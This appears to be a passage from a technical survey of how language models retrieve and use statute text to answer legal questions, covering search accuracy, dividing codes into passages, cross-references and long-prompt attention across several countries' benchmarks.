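In Llama's columns, the retrieved passage is the first result from E5-Mistral-7B with the expanded question.

Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on housing questions by 23.5 points, but the text of the statutes may account for little of that gain. Accuracy rose by 20.3 points when the model was instead given a statement of the rule that GPT-3.5 had written without looking anything up. Llama did slightly better with GPT-3.5's statement than with the retrieved statute. Eviction laws are similar from state to state, so perhaps knowing the typical rule is enough to answer many of these questions. Providing the statutes labelled as relevant led to higher accuracy than GPT-3.5's statement, by 9.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.1 for Llama.

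Llama did no better on housing when the researchers gave it ten retrieved passages one at a time and kept its most confident answer. When E5-Mistral-7B retrieved the passages using the unexpanded question, Llama's accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 70.3% for the first passage alone.

On the bar examination, the labelled passage raised Llama's accuracy by about 20 points. By the paper's argument, this is a ceiling, so a 10-point gain in search can add only 2 points. The measured gains were larger. Expansion raised BM25's recall@10 by 6.3 points, which should have added about 1.2 points to Llama's accuracy, but Llama gained 3.3 points when given ten passages. The expanded search probably found other passages that stated the same rule, which recall@10 didn't count because they had no label. The argument still holds for a particular model, but the ceiling differs between models. It was about 20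 points for Llama 3 8B on these questions, while the larger Llama 3 70B started from 52.2% and gained 16.6 points from the same passages. Current models would probably start higher still.

### Naming the right article in Polish law

*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, published in August 2026, uses 300 questions from the 2024 and 2025 entrance examinations for trainee advocates and legal counsel. The official answer key gives the article on which each answer is based. The search covers 82,508 articles from 1,133 acts, and the governing article is among them for 264 of the questions. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote all the answers, with up to ten articles in its prompt.

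Answer accuracy could not show which search was best, because the model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly without any legal text, leaving only 22 errors to correct. It got 289 questions right with the study's best-ranking search, which sometimes missed the governing article, and 283 when given that article directly, a difference that could be due to chance. Each question has only three options, and a model with some knowledge of Polish law can often eliminate two of them without reading anything. The ministry also publishes the questions and answers, so they may have been in the training data.

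The study therefore also scored citation accuracy, which is how often the model named the correct article as the basis of its answer. Only the first article it named counted.

| Articles in the prompt | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| Governing article | 70.3% |
| Random articles from the right act | 37.7% |
| Random articles from any act | 25.3% |
| First ten from BM25 | 66.0% |

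Giving the model random articles from the right act made it 9.3 points less accurate than giving it no text. On 46 questions, it cited the correct article from memory but a wrong one with these articles in the prompt, and the reverse happened on only 18. The study concludes that plausible but wrong provisions displace correct memories. Plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because articles from unrelated acts lowered accuracy even more. More likely, the model tends to cite whatever is in the prompt. Articles from the right act did less harm partly by chance, because the random draw put the governing article in the first ten for 8% of the searchable questions.

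Citation scores are also more vulnerable to this kind of harm than answer scores, because a neighbouring article is always the wrong one to cite. It can still help a model choose the right option, as it did for some of the small models that Mahadi and colleagues tested on Bangladeshi law.

### How often search has to succeed

These figures give a rough value for (*c* − *a*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀), the success rate above which searching beats not searching. If a failed search returns something like random articles from the right act, that is

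(47.0 − 37.7)/(70.3 − 37.7) = 9.3/32.6 ≈ 0.29

The search then has to find the governing article for at least about 29 questions in 100. If a failed search is as bad as giving the model random articles from any act, the threshold rises to 48 in 100 (21.7/45.0).

The estimate assumes that the model cites the governing article as reliably when it appears among nine other search results as when the experimenter supplies it. It also assumes that the questions on which the search succeeds are no easier to answer with the right citation than the rest, and that failed searches harm the model's answers as much as random articles do. The wrong articles a search returns are closer to the question than random ones, which could make them more misleading or more useful.

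BM25 found the governing article in its first ten results for 201 of the 300 questions (67%). With the values above, the formula predicts a citation accuracy of 59.5% for BM25, but the actual figure was 66.0%. The prediction is too low partly because the 70.3% used for *a*₁ is itself too low, since it covers all 300 questions, including the 36 for which there was apparently no governing article to supply. The true threshold on this examination is therefore probably below 29%. Every search method in the study beat the closed-book score.

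Once the article was in the prompt, its rank made little difference to citation accuracy. The system with the best ranking put the right article first 10.6 percentage points more often than BM25 did, but its citation accuracy was only 1.3 points higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Another system, which merged three ranked lists and favoured the act named in the question, put the right article first for only 51.9% of questions. It had the article in the first ten for 82.2%, however, and matched the 70.3% citation accuracy of the supplied-law condition.

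That system had an advantage because every examination question names the act it concerns, which real users rarely do. BM25 ranked the right article first for 61.7% of the original questions, but for only 50.4% after a model expanded them. Expansion failed here because the Polish questions quote the statutes closely, so they already contain the kind of legal vocabulary that Zheng and colleagues' short housing questions lacked.

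The best-ranking system probably had an unfair advantage as well. It searched machine-written summaries and sample questions attached to the articles. These covered all 264 governing articles but only 27% of the whole collection, so most of the wrong articles had no summaries or questions for the search to match.

### Questions from the public in Belgium and China

Search is harder when the questions come from ordinary people. The Belgian dataset BSARD pairs 1,108 French questions with 22,633 articles from 32 codes, and a question can have up to 100 relevant articles. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) traces the questions to Droits Quotidiens, an organisation of jurists that answers citizens' queries. In the original 2022 tests, the best vector model trained on the dataset had a recall@100 (the share of relevant articles found in the top 100 results)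 of 74.8%, while the best method without such training reached 51.3%.

*Explicitly Integrating Judgment Prediction with Legal Document Retrieval* (2023) later did better on BSARD with generative retrieval, in which a model writes out an article's identifier instead of comparing vectors. The advantage over vector search was clear when the program returned only a few articles. *QABISAR* (2024) improves vector search by learning from a network of links between questions and articles.

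Newer results come from STARD, a Chinese dataset of 1,543 questions based on consultations on a government legal-advice site. Law students labelled the relevant articles, and a question was kept only if two of them agreed. In Su and colleagues' tests, BM25 had a recall@10 of 39.4%, and a vector model trained on the dataset reached 60.6%.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalMALR*, raised this to 82.0% on the 309 test questions. A small language model rewrites the question in several ways, such as translating it into legal terms, adding conditions the person left out, or splitting it into parts. The system searches after each rewrite, about twice per question on average, and a large model, Qwen-Max, then ranks the pooled results. The rewrites vary a lot from run to run. Before further training, across eight runs on each question, recall averaged 87.3% for the best run and 75.1% for the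 worst.

Much of the improvement over BM25 comes from better general-purpose models. An untuned vector model and reranker from the Qwen3 family reached 75.8% with the question as typed. Plain vector search with Qwen-Max as the reranker reached 81.0%, so rewriting the question may have added only about a point on STARD.

Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval*, applied the generative approach to STARD. Each article gets an identifier built from its branch of law, type of rule, title and a short summary, and a list of valid identifiers keeps the model from inventing one. The right article was among the first ten results for 54.4% of questions, compared with 49.5% for a trained vector model and 33.7% for BM25. That BM25 score is lower than the one Su and colleagues reported, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

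Most of the training data consisted of questions that another model wrote in everyday language, ten for each article. Without them, the score fell from 54.4% to 41.3%. Because the model stores the index in its parameters, an amended code would presumably require more training, whereas BM25 only needs the new text.

Li and colleagues also tested their system on 118 harder questions, many of them from users of a commercial legal service, with an average of 7.2 relevant articles each. The first ten results contained at least one relevant article for 99.2% of the questions, but only 68.4% of the relevant articles overall. Similarly, for Ana's question, a search that returned only section 1 would count as a success under the looser measure, but the model would still lack the text establishing that a pet fee is a deposit and that the landlord owes double.

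## Dividing a statute into passages and following its cross-references

A search can return only the passages that someone has divided the code into. Vector search gives each passage a single vector, so a whole housing code stored as one passage would match every housing question about equally well. Shorter passages match particular questions more closely and take up less of the prompt, but they may separate a rule from its definition or exception.

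Suppose Carla rents the flat above her landlord's. Her tenancy ended 25 days ago, and he still has her $500 deposit. If the search returns only sections 1 and 4 of the Deposit Act, he seems to be four days late and to owe her $1,000. But under section 3, section 1 does not apply to him because he lives in the same building. He has therefore missed no deadline under the Act and owes Carla nothing under section 4. When she gets her $500 back depends on her lease or on other law. A search could easily rank section 3 low because it doesn't mention deposits or deadlines, and nothing in section 1 shows that an exception exists.

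### Cutting up the German Civil Code

*Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared 21 ways of dividing the German Civil Code, using a version with 2,455 sections. The comparison used 525 questions from laypeople, each with an average of 1.7 relevant sections. In one question, a woman has moved out, the building has a new landlord, and she wants to know the deadline for demanding her deposit back. Answering her requires a section on time limits for claims and another on rent deposits.

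Some of the methods split the statute along its own structure, into sections, subsections, sentences or single propositions (statements with one legal consequence each). Others did not follow that structure. Fixed-size windows cut the text after a set length, with some overlap between windows. "Lumber" chunking had a language model choose where each passage ended. Clustering gave similar provisions from different parts of the code one shared vector, and a method called RAPTOR first searched machine-written summaries of such groups.

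For every type of unit, the program took the 100 best matches, assigned their scores to the sections they came from and kept the ten highest-scoring sections. Recall@10 was 0.47 for subsections and 0.46 for sections. Sentences and propositions came next, and fixed-size windows and Lumber chunking came last.

Every method answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare them question by question. They first used Friedman's test, which ranks all the methods on each question and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. The average ranks did differ by more than that (*p* < 0.0001), but this test can't identify which methods differ, so the researchers then compared sections with each of the other 20 methods in a paired permutation test. If two methods are equally good, which one scores higher on a given question is a matter of chance. The test therefore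 repeatedly swaps their scores at random and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the real one.

Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about one significant difference by chance if all the methods were equally good. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold. After the correction, sections did not differ significantly from subsections, sentences or propositions, and they were significantly better than all the other methods.

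So the 0.01 lead of subsections means little, and sections were faster to index, taking 51 seconds compared with about three minutes for subsections and 9 to 12 hours for Lumber chunking. The scoring may have put some of the other methods at a disadvantage, because a window that spans three sections gives its score to all three and can fill three of the ten places. But the result held when Prior and colleagues counted the first 25 sections instead.

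When a cut separates a rule from its exception, it harms the reader in a way that recall does not measure. Under section 112 of the Code, a minor with permission to run a business can make any contract the business requires, except those that need a family court's approval. Lumber chunking separated this rule from its exception. Splitting by sentence does too, but this hardly lowered the scores because the program always went back to the full section. A legal tool can do the same by searching small pieces and putting whole sections in the prompt.

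Where a statute is divided matters more if the passages themselves go into the prompt. In *NitiBench* (2025), Akarajaradwong and colleagues divided 35 Thai financial laws into passages by length, using several settings. Under every setting, at least 41.7% of the sections did not appear whole in any passage, and about 20% were too long to fit in a passage under any setting.

In *StrucChunk*, Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) later tested search on 3,730 questions about these laws. With fixed-size passages, the right section was among the first five results for 59.4% of questions. With one passage per section, plus headings and short summaries of any provisions it cites, the figure was 85.6%. Most of this gap probably arose because the fixed-size index left out every passage that did not contain a complete section. By Akarajaradwong and colleagues' count, that index contained the right section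 for only 2,625 questions, or 70.4%. The search succeeded on about 84% of those questions, close to the other method's score on the full set.

### Questions that depend on a cross-reference

Keeping sections whole does not help when the missing text is in another section. In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a test of this from seven long legal documents in Danish and seven in Polish. One Danish question asks whether the state pays for free counselling for children with disabilities. The answer is in section 201, which makes the state pay for the advisory service "according to section 163". Only section 163 identifies this service as one for children with reduced physical or mental function, so section 201 looks irrelevant until someone follows the reference.

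To find such cases, Jalocha and Michelsen used a program to pick out every passage that explicitly refers to another. They gave a language model each passage, the provisions it cites and their neighbours, and had it write a question meant to be impossible to match to the passage without following the reference. They then searched the plain passages with BM25 and the vector model BGE-M3, and discarded any question for which either ranked the target passage in the top ten. Finally, they used a second prompt to have the language model check the remaining questions. Only 300 of 4,299 Polish candidates and 158 of 3,111 Danish ones remained.

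The filter selected questions on which plain search fails, so Jalocha and Michelsen tested whether adding context to each passage would help. A large model read each document in full and wrote a short introduction to every passage, which was added to the passage before indexing. With these introductions, BGE-M3 reached a recall@10 of 0.551 in Danish and 0.587 in Polish, and BM25 reached 0.392 and 0.470. These figures do not show how much the introductions would help with ordinary questions, most of which the filter would have removed.

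The quality of the introductions mattered more than the choice of search model. When a smaller model wrote them, BGE-M3's recall fell to 0.399 and 0.417, but replacing BGE-M3 with a smaller search model made almost no difference. In the failures the researchers read, the introduction often repeated the passage, described the wrong topic or left out the detail that mattered.

Provisions cited by the target ranked above it for 17 of 22 Polish questions that the researchers checked by hand and 16 of 24 Danish ones. A model needs both passages to answer, so this may not be a fault, but a prompt with section 163 alone would describe the counselling and leave out who pays.

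Two authors without legal training judged about 80% of the questions sampled by hand to be sound. The model often wrote a flawed question when a reference introduced an exception to the rule in the same passage, as in "except as provided in section 55", so exceptions may be underrepresented.

### Links between Korean fire-safety rules

In Korea, the answer to a fire-safety question is often several documents away from the act the question seems to be about. The act sets out principles and leaves the details to a decree, which may in turn leave them to a rule or a technical standard. *SearchFireSafety*, the benchmark in *Beyond Case Law*, covers 131 of these statutes and regulations, divided into 4,467 provisions.

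One real question is whether an open corridor counts towards the "floor area" used to decide if a storey is legally windowless. Windowless storeys may need sprinklers. The fire-safety decree sets the test but uses the definition of floor area from a decree under the Building Act. Under that definition, floor area is measured from the centrelines of the walls, and there is no mention of windows or fire.

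The benchmark represents the law as a graph, in which each provision is a point and each citation is an arrow from the citing provision to the cited one. Most arrows come from hyperlinks on the government's legal website. References within a statute often have no hyperlink, so a program finds them by their wording.

The structure-aware search starts with the 15 best results of an ordinary vector search. Each result *s* passes part of its similarity score, *S*(*s*), to every provision *n* that it cites:

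bonus(*n*) = (1/*L*(*n*)) · Σ *S*(*s*)/*L*(*s*)

new score(*n*) = *S*(*n*) + 0.3 · bonus(*n*) · (1 − *S*(*n*))

*L*(*s*) is the logarithm of one plus the number of provisions that *s* cites, and *L*(*n*) is the logarithm of one plus the number that cite *n*. Dividing by them keeps provisions that cite many others, or are cited by many, from dominating the results. Suppose section 4 of the Deposit Act is among the top results with a similarity of 0.70, and section 1 has a similarity of only 0.40. Section 4 cites one provision, and two provisions cite section 1, so with natural logarithms section 1's score rises to 0.57. If 200 provisions cited section 1, its score would rise only to 0.43.

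On 876 questions that the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, this raised one vector model's recall@10 from 48.7% to 53.3%. BGE-M3, which started out better, improved only from 53.8% to 54.7%. Training BGE-M3 on the fire-safety rules raised its recall to 57.3%, and the links added another 1.1 points. On this benchmark, then, using a better vector model helped at least as much as adding the links.

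### Answering from part of the law

An incomplete search gives the model some of the law it needs. GPT-4o answered the fire agency's questions and then graded its own answers. It accepted 59.0% of the answers written with all the relevant provisions in the prompt, 44.0% of those written with five search results and 24.5% of those written with no law. It was a somewhat stricter grader than human reviewers.

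A second set of questions in *Beyond Case Law* tests whether models notice when a cited provision is missing. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about pairs of linked provisions, and the researchers removed those that could be answered from the citing provision alone, which left 3,395. Every question included the option that it could not be answered from the information given. When the prompt left out the cited provision, only that option was scored as correct.

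| Model | Correct, no law | Correct, both provisions | Declined, both provisions | Declined, cited provision missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 8.1% | 52.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 5.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 5.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 4.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 13.4% | 72.1% |

The four open models answered about half of the questions they should have declined. GPT-4o did better, but it also declined 13.4% of the questions it had enough information to answer. However, it made few outright errors when the prompt included both provisions (1.3%, compared with 9.5% for Qwen3-32B). These are all older models, and newer ones may decline more reliably.

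Some answers scored as wrong may have stated the law correctly. The models got more than half of these questions right from memory, so a model could have recalled the missing definition correctly and been marked wrong for using it. But the models were instructed to rely only on the text provided, and a user who checked such an answer against that text would find no support for it.

Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models more accurate when they were given either no law or both provisions, but less likely to decline to answer when a provision was missing. A developer who tested them only with the complete law would see an improvement and would not notice the second effect.

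Carla's case is harder than these in one respect, because section 1 of the Deposit Act reads like a complete rule. A model given only that section has no reason to decline to answer. The Korean rules explicitly refer to a definition elsewhere, so a careful model can detect that the definition is missing.

### Restoring the context, and what it costs

Suppose a search for Carla's question finds only section 1. The table shows what various remedies would add to the prompt.

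| What the program adds | Sections in the prompt | Words of text | Answer the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 15 | The landlord is late |
| The Act's title, as a heading | 1 | 17 | The landlord is late |
| The definition | 1, 2 | 35 | The landlord is late |
| Provisions that section 1 cites | 1 | 15 | The landlord is late |
| Provisions that cite section 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 52 | The deadline does not apply |
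| The whole Act | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 72 | The deadline does not apply |

Following citations forwards, as the Korean system does, finds nothing here because section 1 cites no other provision. The exception cites the rule, so the program has to follow that citation backwards to find the exception. Following citations in both directions still misses section 2, which defines "security deposit" without naming any section that uses the term. Prior and colleagues call such a link an implicit reference. In the German code, any section that mentions a "consumer" depends on the definition in section 13, usually without citing it. The whole Act is the only remedy in the table that supplies everything needed for both Carla's question and Ana's pet fee.

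Headings and introductions add little or nothing to the prompt's length, since a program can use them for matching and then leave them out of the prompt. But they take time to prepare. Prior and colleagues needed 38 to 52 minutes to have a model write introductions for one code, and sections with these introductions did significantly worse than plain ones. Introductions seem to help when a passage makes no sense alone, as in Jalocha and Michelsen's questions, and otherwise may only weaken the match. Singh and colleagues apply the first part of the remedy for Carla by adding to each section 200-character summaries of up to three provisions it cites. Section 3 would then carry a summary of section 1, including the deposits and deadline, and her search could find it. On the Thai questions whose governing section cites other provisions, these summaries improved results by 2.3%.

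Following cross-references gives the model more text to process, and the measured gains are small. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for the Japanese Civil Code in which following citations typically increases the number of articles from ten to between 11 and 17. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found no clear effect from adding cited sections to the results of their search of Thai law.

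In *TUSI*, Karimi, Safayani and Basiri (2026) added everything linked to the retrieved articles of Iranian law, including commentary and Supreme Court rulings. Recall@5 rose by up to 8 points, to 41.2% for the best model. Part of that gain may come from returning more text, because the program adds every linked item instead of choosing among them. On about 500 bar examination questions, the model they tested scored 33.0% without the text of the law, 36.8% with ordinary retrieval and 37.7% with the links. The gain from adding the links is only four or five questions. Karimi and colleagues warn that heavily cited articles bring in a lot of irrelevant text.

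Of the ways to expand a search result, retrieving the whole section around a matching subsection adds the most text. In *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026) searched 58 German codes with the facts of 12,037 cases from the Federal Court of Justice and checked whether the first five results included the provisions that the court cited. Adding the full section increased the average result nearly sixfold, from 70.6 words to 415.0. Recall, the share of cited provisions found, rose by about half, from about 9.6% to 15.0%, as calculated from the paper's figures for recall per thousand words. Following citations from single sentences raised recall by only about 5%. Every form of expansion gave lower recall per thousand words than no expansion.

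That measure heavily favours short passages, and it doesn't count an exception that changes the answer unless the court cited it. But long passages do have a drawback, since a model can overlook the right section in a long prompt. Five expanded results in the German test total about 2,075 words, enough space for 29 subsections without their surrounding text. The study kept the number of results at five, so it doesn't show whether the five expanded results or the 29 subsections would contain more of the law that the court relied on. Tools such as STARA, which surveys whole codes, also use the statute's structure.

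## Long prompts and attention to the right section

One way to keep a rule together with its definitions and exceptions is to skip the search and put the whole law in the prompt. Real acts are much longer than the Deposit Act, but many now fit. The Korean Building Act and its regulations come to about 546,000 tokens, and some current models accept a million. A whole US state code is still far too long, so this option exists only for a single act or field of law.

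Supplying all of the law also costs more. A prompt with all of the Korean building law is more than 150 times as long as ten average-length passages from Zheng and colleagues' collection, which come to about 3,500 tokens. Jalocha and Michelsen point out that a provider can store the processed text and reuse it for the next question. This saves money, but the model still has to pick out the right section from the same amount of text.

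### Whole laws compared with search

In NitiBench, Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They gave all 35 Thai financial laws at once, about 1.2 million tokens, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only one of their models with a large enough context window. Each section had an identifier so that the model could cite it. They used about 750 general questions, each governed by one section, and 50 tax questions, drawn from official rulings, that often depend on several sections. The table below reports coverage, a score out of 100 for how much of the reference answer the model's answer contains.

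| Law in the prompt | Model | General: coverage | General: right sections cited | Tax: coverage | Tax: right sections cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.6 | 19.7% | 46.0 | 45.8% |
| Search results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1 | 92.0% | 51.0 | 38.9% |
| All 35 laws | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2 | 76.5% | 36.0 | 41.0% |
| Governing sections only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.2 | 99.9% | 52.0 | 69.4% |

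Search looks clearly better here, but the comparison is also between different models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran Gemini with search results in a separate experiment on all the general questions, and its coverage was 86.5. About half of the seven-point gap in the table therefore seems to come from the difference between Claude and Gemini. That difference is less likely to explain the loss in citations, because Gemini itself cited 89.2% of the right sections with search results and 76.5% with all the laws.

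On the tax questions, Gemini's coverage was 44.0 when it was given search results and 36.0 when it was given all the laws, although it cited slightly more of the right sections with all the laws. There were 50 questions, so the eight-point difference is equivalent to four answers.

The researchers also used Gemini to search, asking it to read all 35 laws and list the relevant sections. Its first ten results included the right section for 80.7% of the general questions, compared with 94.5% for the best trained vector model and 73.3% for BM25. On the tax questions, it found 56.6% of the relevant sections, about the same as the best vector model (55.5%). Reading all the laws may help more when recognizing a relevant section takes some reasoning.

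Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better. NitiBench+, a newer benchmark by the same group (Akarajaradwong and colleagues), doesn't show whether one does, because it has no condition with a whole code in the prompt. Its collection has also grown to 106,041 sections.

### Korean building law in one prompt

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Less is Better*, put the Korean Building Act and its regulations in a prompt to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their 171 questions came from a collection of official interpretations, and no provision states the answers outright. The model first listed the provisions relevant to a question, then answered it from a second prompt that contained only those provisions. GPT-4o judged whether the answer reached the same conclusion as the official one.

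When the first prompt asked for everything related to the question, 63.2% of the final answers were right. Telling the model to follow cross-references step by step gave 60.8%, and telling it to work through the levels of legislation in order gave 57.9%. The "less" in the title therefore refers to instructions, not to the amount of law. These results are weak evidence that less instruction is better, because the best prompt got only nine more questions right than the worst. When the prompt also listed the titles of all the provisions, the gap shrank to two questions and the order reversed.

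The study didn't test an ordinary search system, so it can't show whether the long prompt was worth using instead. The 63% accuracy may also be less impressive than it sounds. The example question that Lee and Lee print has a yes-or-no answer, and if most of the others do too, guessing would get about half right.

One detail does favour the whole-law prompt. When told to follow cross-references, the model listed the Act's article of definitions for 101 of the 171 questions, although the questions seldom mention that article. A search for Ana's pet fee would probably miss a definition in an article like this.

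### Quoting and locating a subsection

A model has to find the right section in a long prompt before it can apply it. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, tested this skill on its own, with tasks that a new paralegal should get almost entirely right. In one task, the prompt contains sections of the United States Code and the model must quote the subsection at a given citation. In another, the model must give the citation for a given line of text. The researchers made the prompts longer by adding other sections of the Code, in random order. Each figure below comes from 100 prompts.

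| Maximum prompt size (tokens) | Quote: GPT-4-turbo | Quote: GPT-4o | Locate: GPT-4-turbo | Locate: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 84% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| 16,000 | 64% | 65% | 90% | 96% |
| 32,000 | 38% | 48% | 77% | 96% |
| 64,000 | 19% | 53% | 51% | 95% |
| 128,000 | 12% | 30% | 34% | 79% |

GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since its training data ends after the researchers published the test. Even so, it could quote fewer than a third of the subsections in the longest prompts.

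Both models were much worse at quoting a subsection from its citation than at locating a line of text. A likely reason is that many sections share labels such as (a)(1)(B), whereas the researchers excluded lines of text that closely resembled another line in the prompt. In earlier work on tax law, Blair-Stanek and colleagues saw GPT-3 answer a question about section 152(d)(2)(C) by analysing the text of section 152(d)(2)(D).

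Training can fix much of this, at least in short prompts. After fine-tuning on 9,900 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at quoting the Code rose from 52% to 100% on the 4,000-token version. On a separate set of 276 tax cases, which require applying a subsection as well as finding it, the same model's accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 60.9%.

More recent results on Canadian law also suggest that training helps. When the prompt included the act, Qwen3-4B cited 57.9% of the sections used in the reference answers, and the version that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned cited 78.1%. Without the act, the figures were 9.8% and 16.5%.

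As a BLT prompt grows, the requested subsection can be further from either end, more sections resemble it, and there is more text overall. Any of these could lower accuracy. Reordering the prompt might correct for position, removing similar sections would help with resemblance, and only a shorter prompt would help with length.

### How attention divides its weight

Similar sections and sheer length both plausibly cause trouble because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each token that it processes, the model gives every token it can attend to a score *s* and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

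*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

A language model combines information from tokens in proportion to the weight it gives each one. It does this many times in parallel in every layer.

To simplify, we can treat each section as a single item with one score. If section 1 scores 6 points more than each unrelated section for Ben's question about his late deposit, then each unrelated section gets exp(−6), or about 0.0025, times the weight of section 1. With 100 unrelated sections in the prompt, section 1 has 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the total weight, but with 10,000 it has only 4%.

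A similar section takes much more weight from section 1 than an unrelated one does. Suppose the prompt contains no unrelated sections but has ten other rules on returning deposits, for shops, caravans, storage units and so on, and each scores half a point less than section 1. Each one gets exp(−0.5), or 0.61, times the weight of section 1, whose share falls to 1/(1 + 6.1), or 14%. About 2,400 unrelated sections would have the same effect.

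The formula describes standard attention exactly, but the idea that diluted weight leads to wrong answers is a hypothesis. Training can widen the gap between scores, and different parts of a model attend to different things, so the right section can get a small share of the weight in one part of the model without causing an error. The model also has to avoid confusing the rules after it has attended to them, and a rule for homes may differ from a rule for shops by a single word.

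### Position

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, made the position effect widely known. According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, and models used information in the middle of a prompt much less than information at the start or end.

Newer models still show this effect on some tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school maths problems at different points in 8,000-token prompts. When the problem was in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models tested to within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Adding the second copy in the middle helped less, raising Kimi to 92% and MiMo to 70% but leaving Qwen at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, a copy at the end fully restored accuracy for two of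 four models and left the other two 10 and 12 points short.

This set-up placed the task itself in the middle of the prompt, surrounded by filler that included worked solutions, so a model could fail to identify which problem to solve. Most legal prompts instead have the question at the end and only the governing section in the middle.

The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, accuracy on word-level and paragraph-level tasks was lowest in the middle of the document, but most models were best at filling in a missing sentence there. *MGAL* attributes the second result to shallow cues, such as repeated words, rather than a good understanding of the middle.

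*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the U-shape mathematically from the structure of the models. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Early tokens therefore influence the answer through the many tokens that follow them, and the last tokens influence it directly. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. By this account, the bias exists before training starts, and in the study's experiment the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. The study describes the bias as inevitable but leaves open whether special training could remove it, and its predictions still need testing on full-sized models.

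Experiments on legal text have so far found little sign of a U-shape, in which accuracy is lowest for text in the middle of the prompt. Blair-Stanek and colleagues saw no pattern by position in 5,000 prompts on invented statutes of 127 lines, or in their tasks on the United States Code. On court transcripts, GPT-4 generally did worse the later the requested line appeared. But these tasks name the exact citation or text to look for. A governing section that the model has to recognise from a tenant's story may be easier to overlook in the middle of a prompt. *GPBam*, which reorders and pads its prompts, is one of the few legal benchmarks to test this on written cases.

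### The surrounding text

*Beyond the Haystack* (Xia, Srikumar and colleagues, 2025) changes the order of a document's words but keeps the words the same, so length can't explain the results. The documents are US court opinions, not statutes, and the researchers chose recent ones that the five models could not have seen in training. A model had to report whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, whether the opinion mentions a particular judge, or whether it contains a particular citation. Half of the citations were fakes, made by swapping two digits of real ones. The researchers tested the models on each opinion intact, with nearby text shuffled, and with the whole document shuffled.

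| Model | Intact | Nearby text shuffled | Whole document shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 55.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.5% | 65.2% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.8% | 73.6% | 96.1% |

All five models were 9 to 15 points more accurate at finding details in a completely scrambled opinion than in an intact one. The gap was larger for longer opinions. Gemini's error rate rose about three times as fast with length in intact opinions as in scrambled ones. Accuracy was unrelated to where the detail appeared in the document.

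Xia and colleagues suggest that a model follows coherent text from sentence to sentence but, when the text makes no sense, simply looks for the detail. This is a guess, as they didn't examine the models' internal workings. But the result casts doubt on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which researchers insert an unrelated sentence into a long document and ask the model to find it. A high score may overstate how well a model finds one section among its neighbours in a real act.

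Surrounding text can also make it harder to judge a passage's relevance. Statutes often use vague terms that courts later explain. In *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning*, Wang and Savelka (2026) ranked 26,959 sentences from court decisions by how well they explain 42 terms in the United States Code. Law students had labelled each sentence from no value (0) to high value (3). The ranking score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when better sentences appear nearer the top of the first ten. A high-value sentence is worth 7 points in first place and 3.5 in third, and the total is divided by the highest possible total.

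The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model that rates text but does not write it, with different amounts of context. Given only the sentence, it scored 0.58. Adding the statutory provision that contains the term raised the score to 0.66, but also putting the sentence inside its surrounding paragraph lowered it to 0.59. The drop was largest for terms with many sentences but few useful ones. For those terms, the model scored 0.53 with the provision and the sentence, 0.51 with the sentence inside its paragraph, and 0.28 with both the separate sentence and the paragraph.

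Adding the relevant law helped, but adding the text around the sentence did not. The second result may be specific to small fine-tuned models, since the detailed figures on added paragraphs cover only ModernBERT. GPT-5.4 had the best score of any model, 0.82, with prompts that contained the term, the provision and a batch of 25 sentences. The study doesn't report a score for GPT-5.4 with the surrounding paragraphs included.

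### Length by itself

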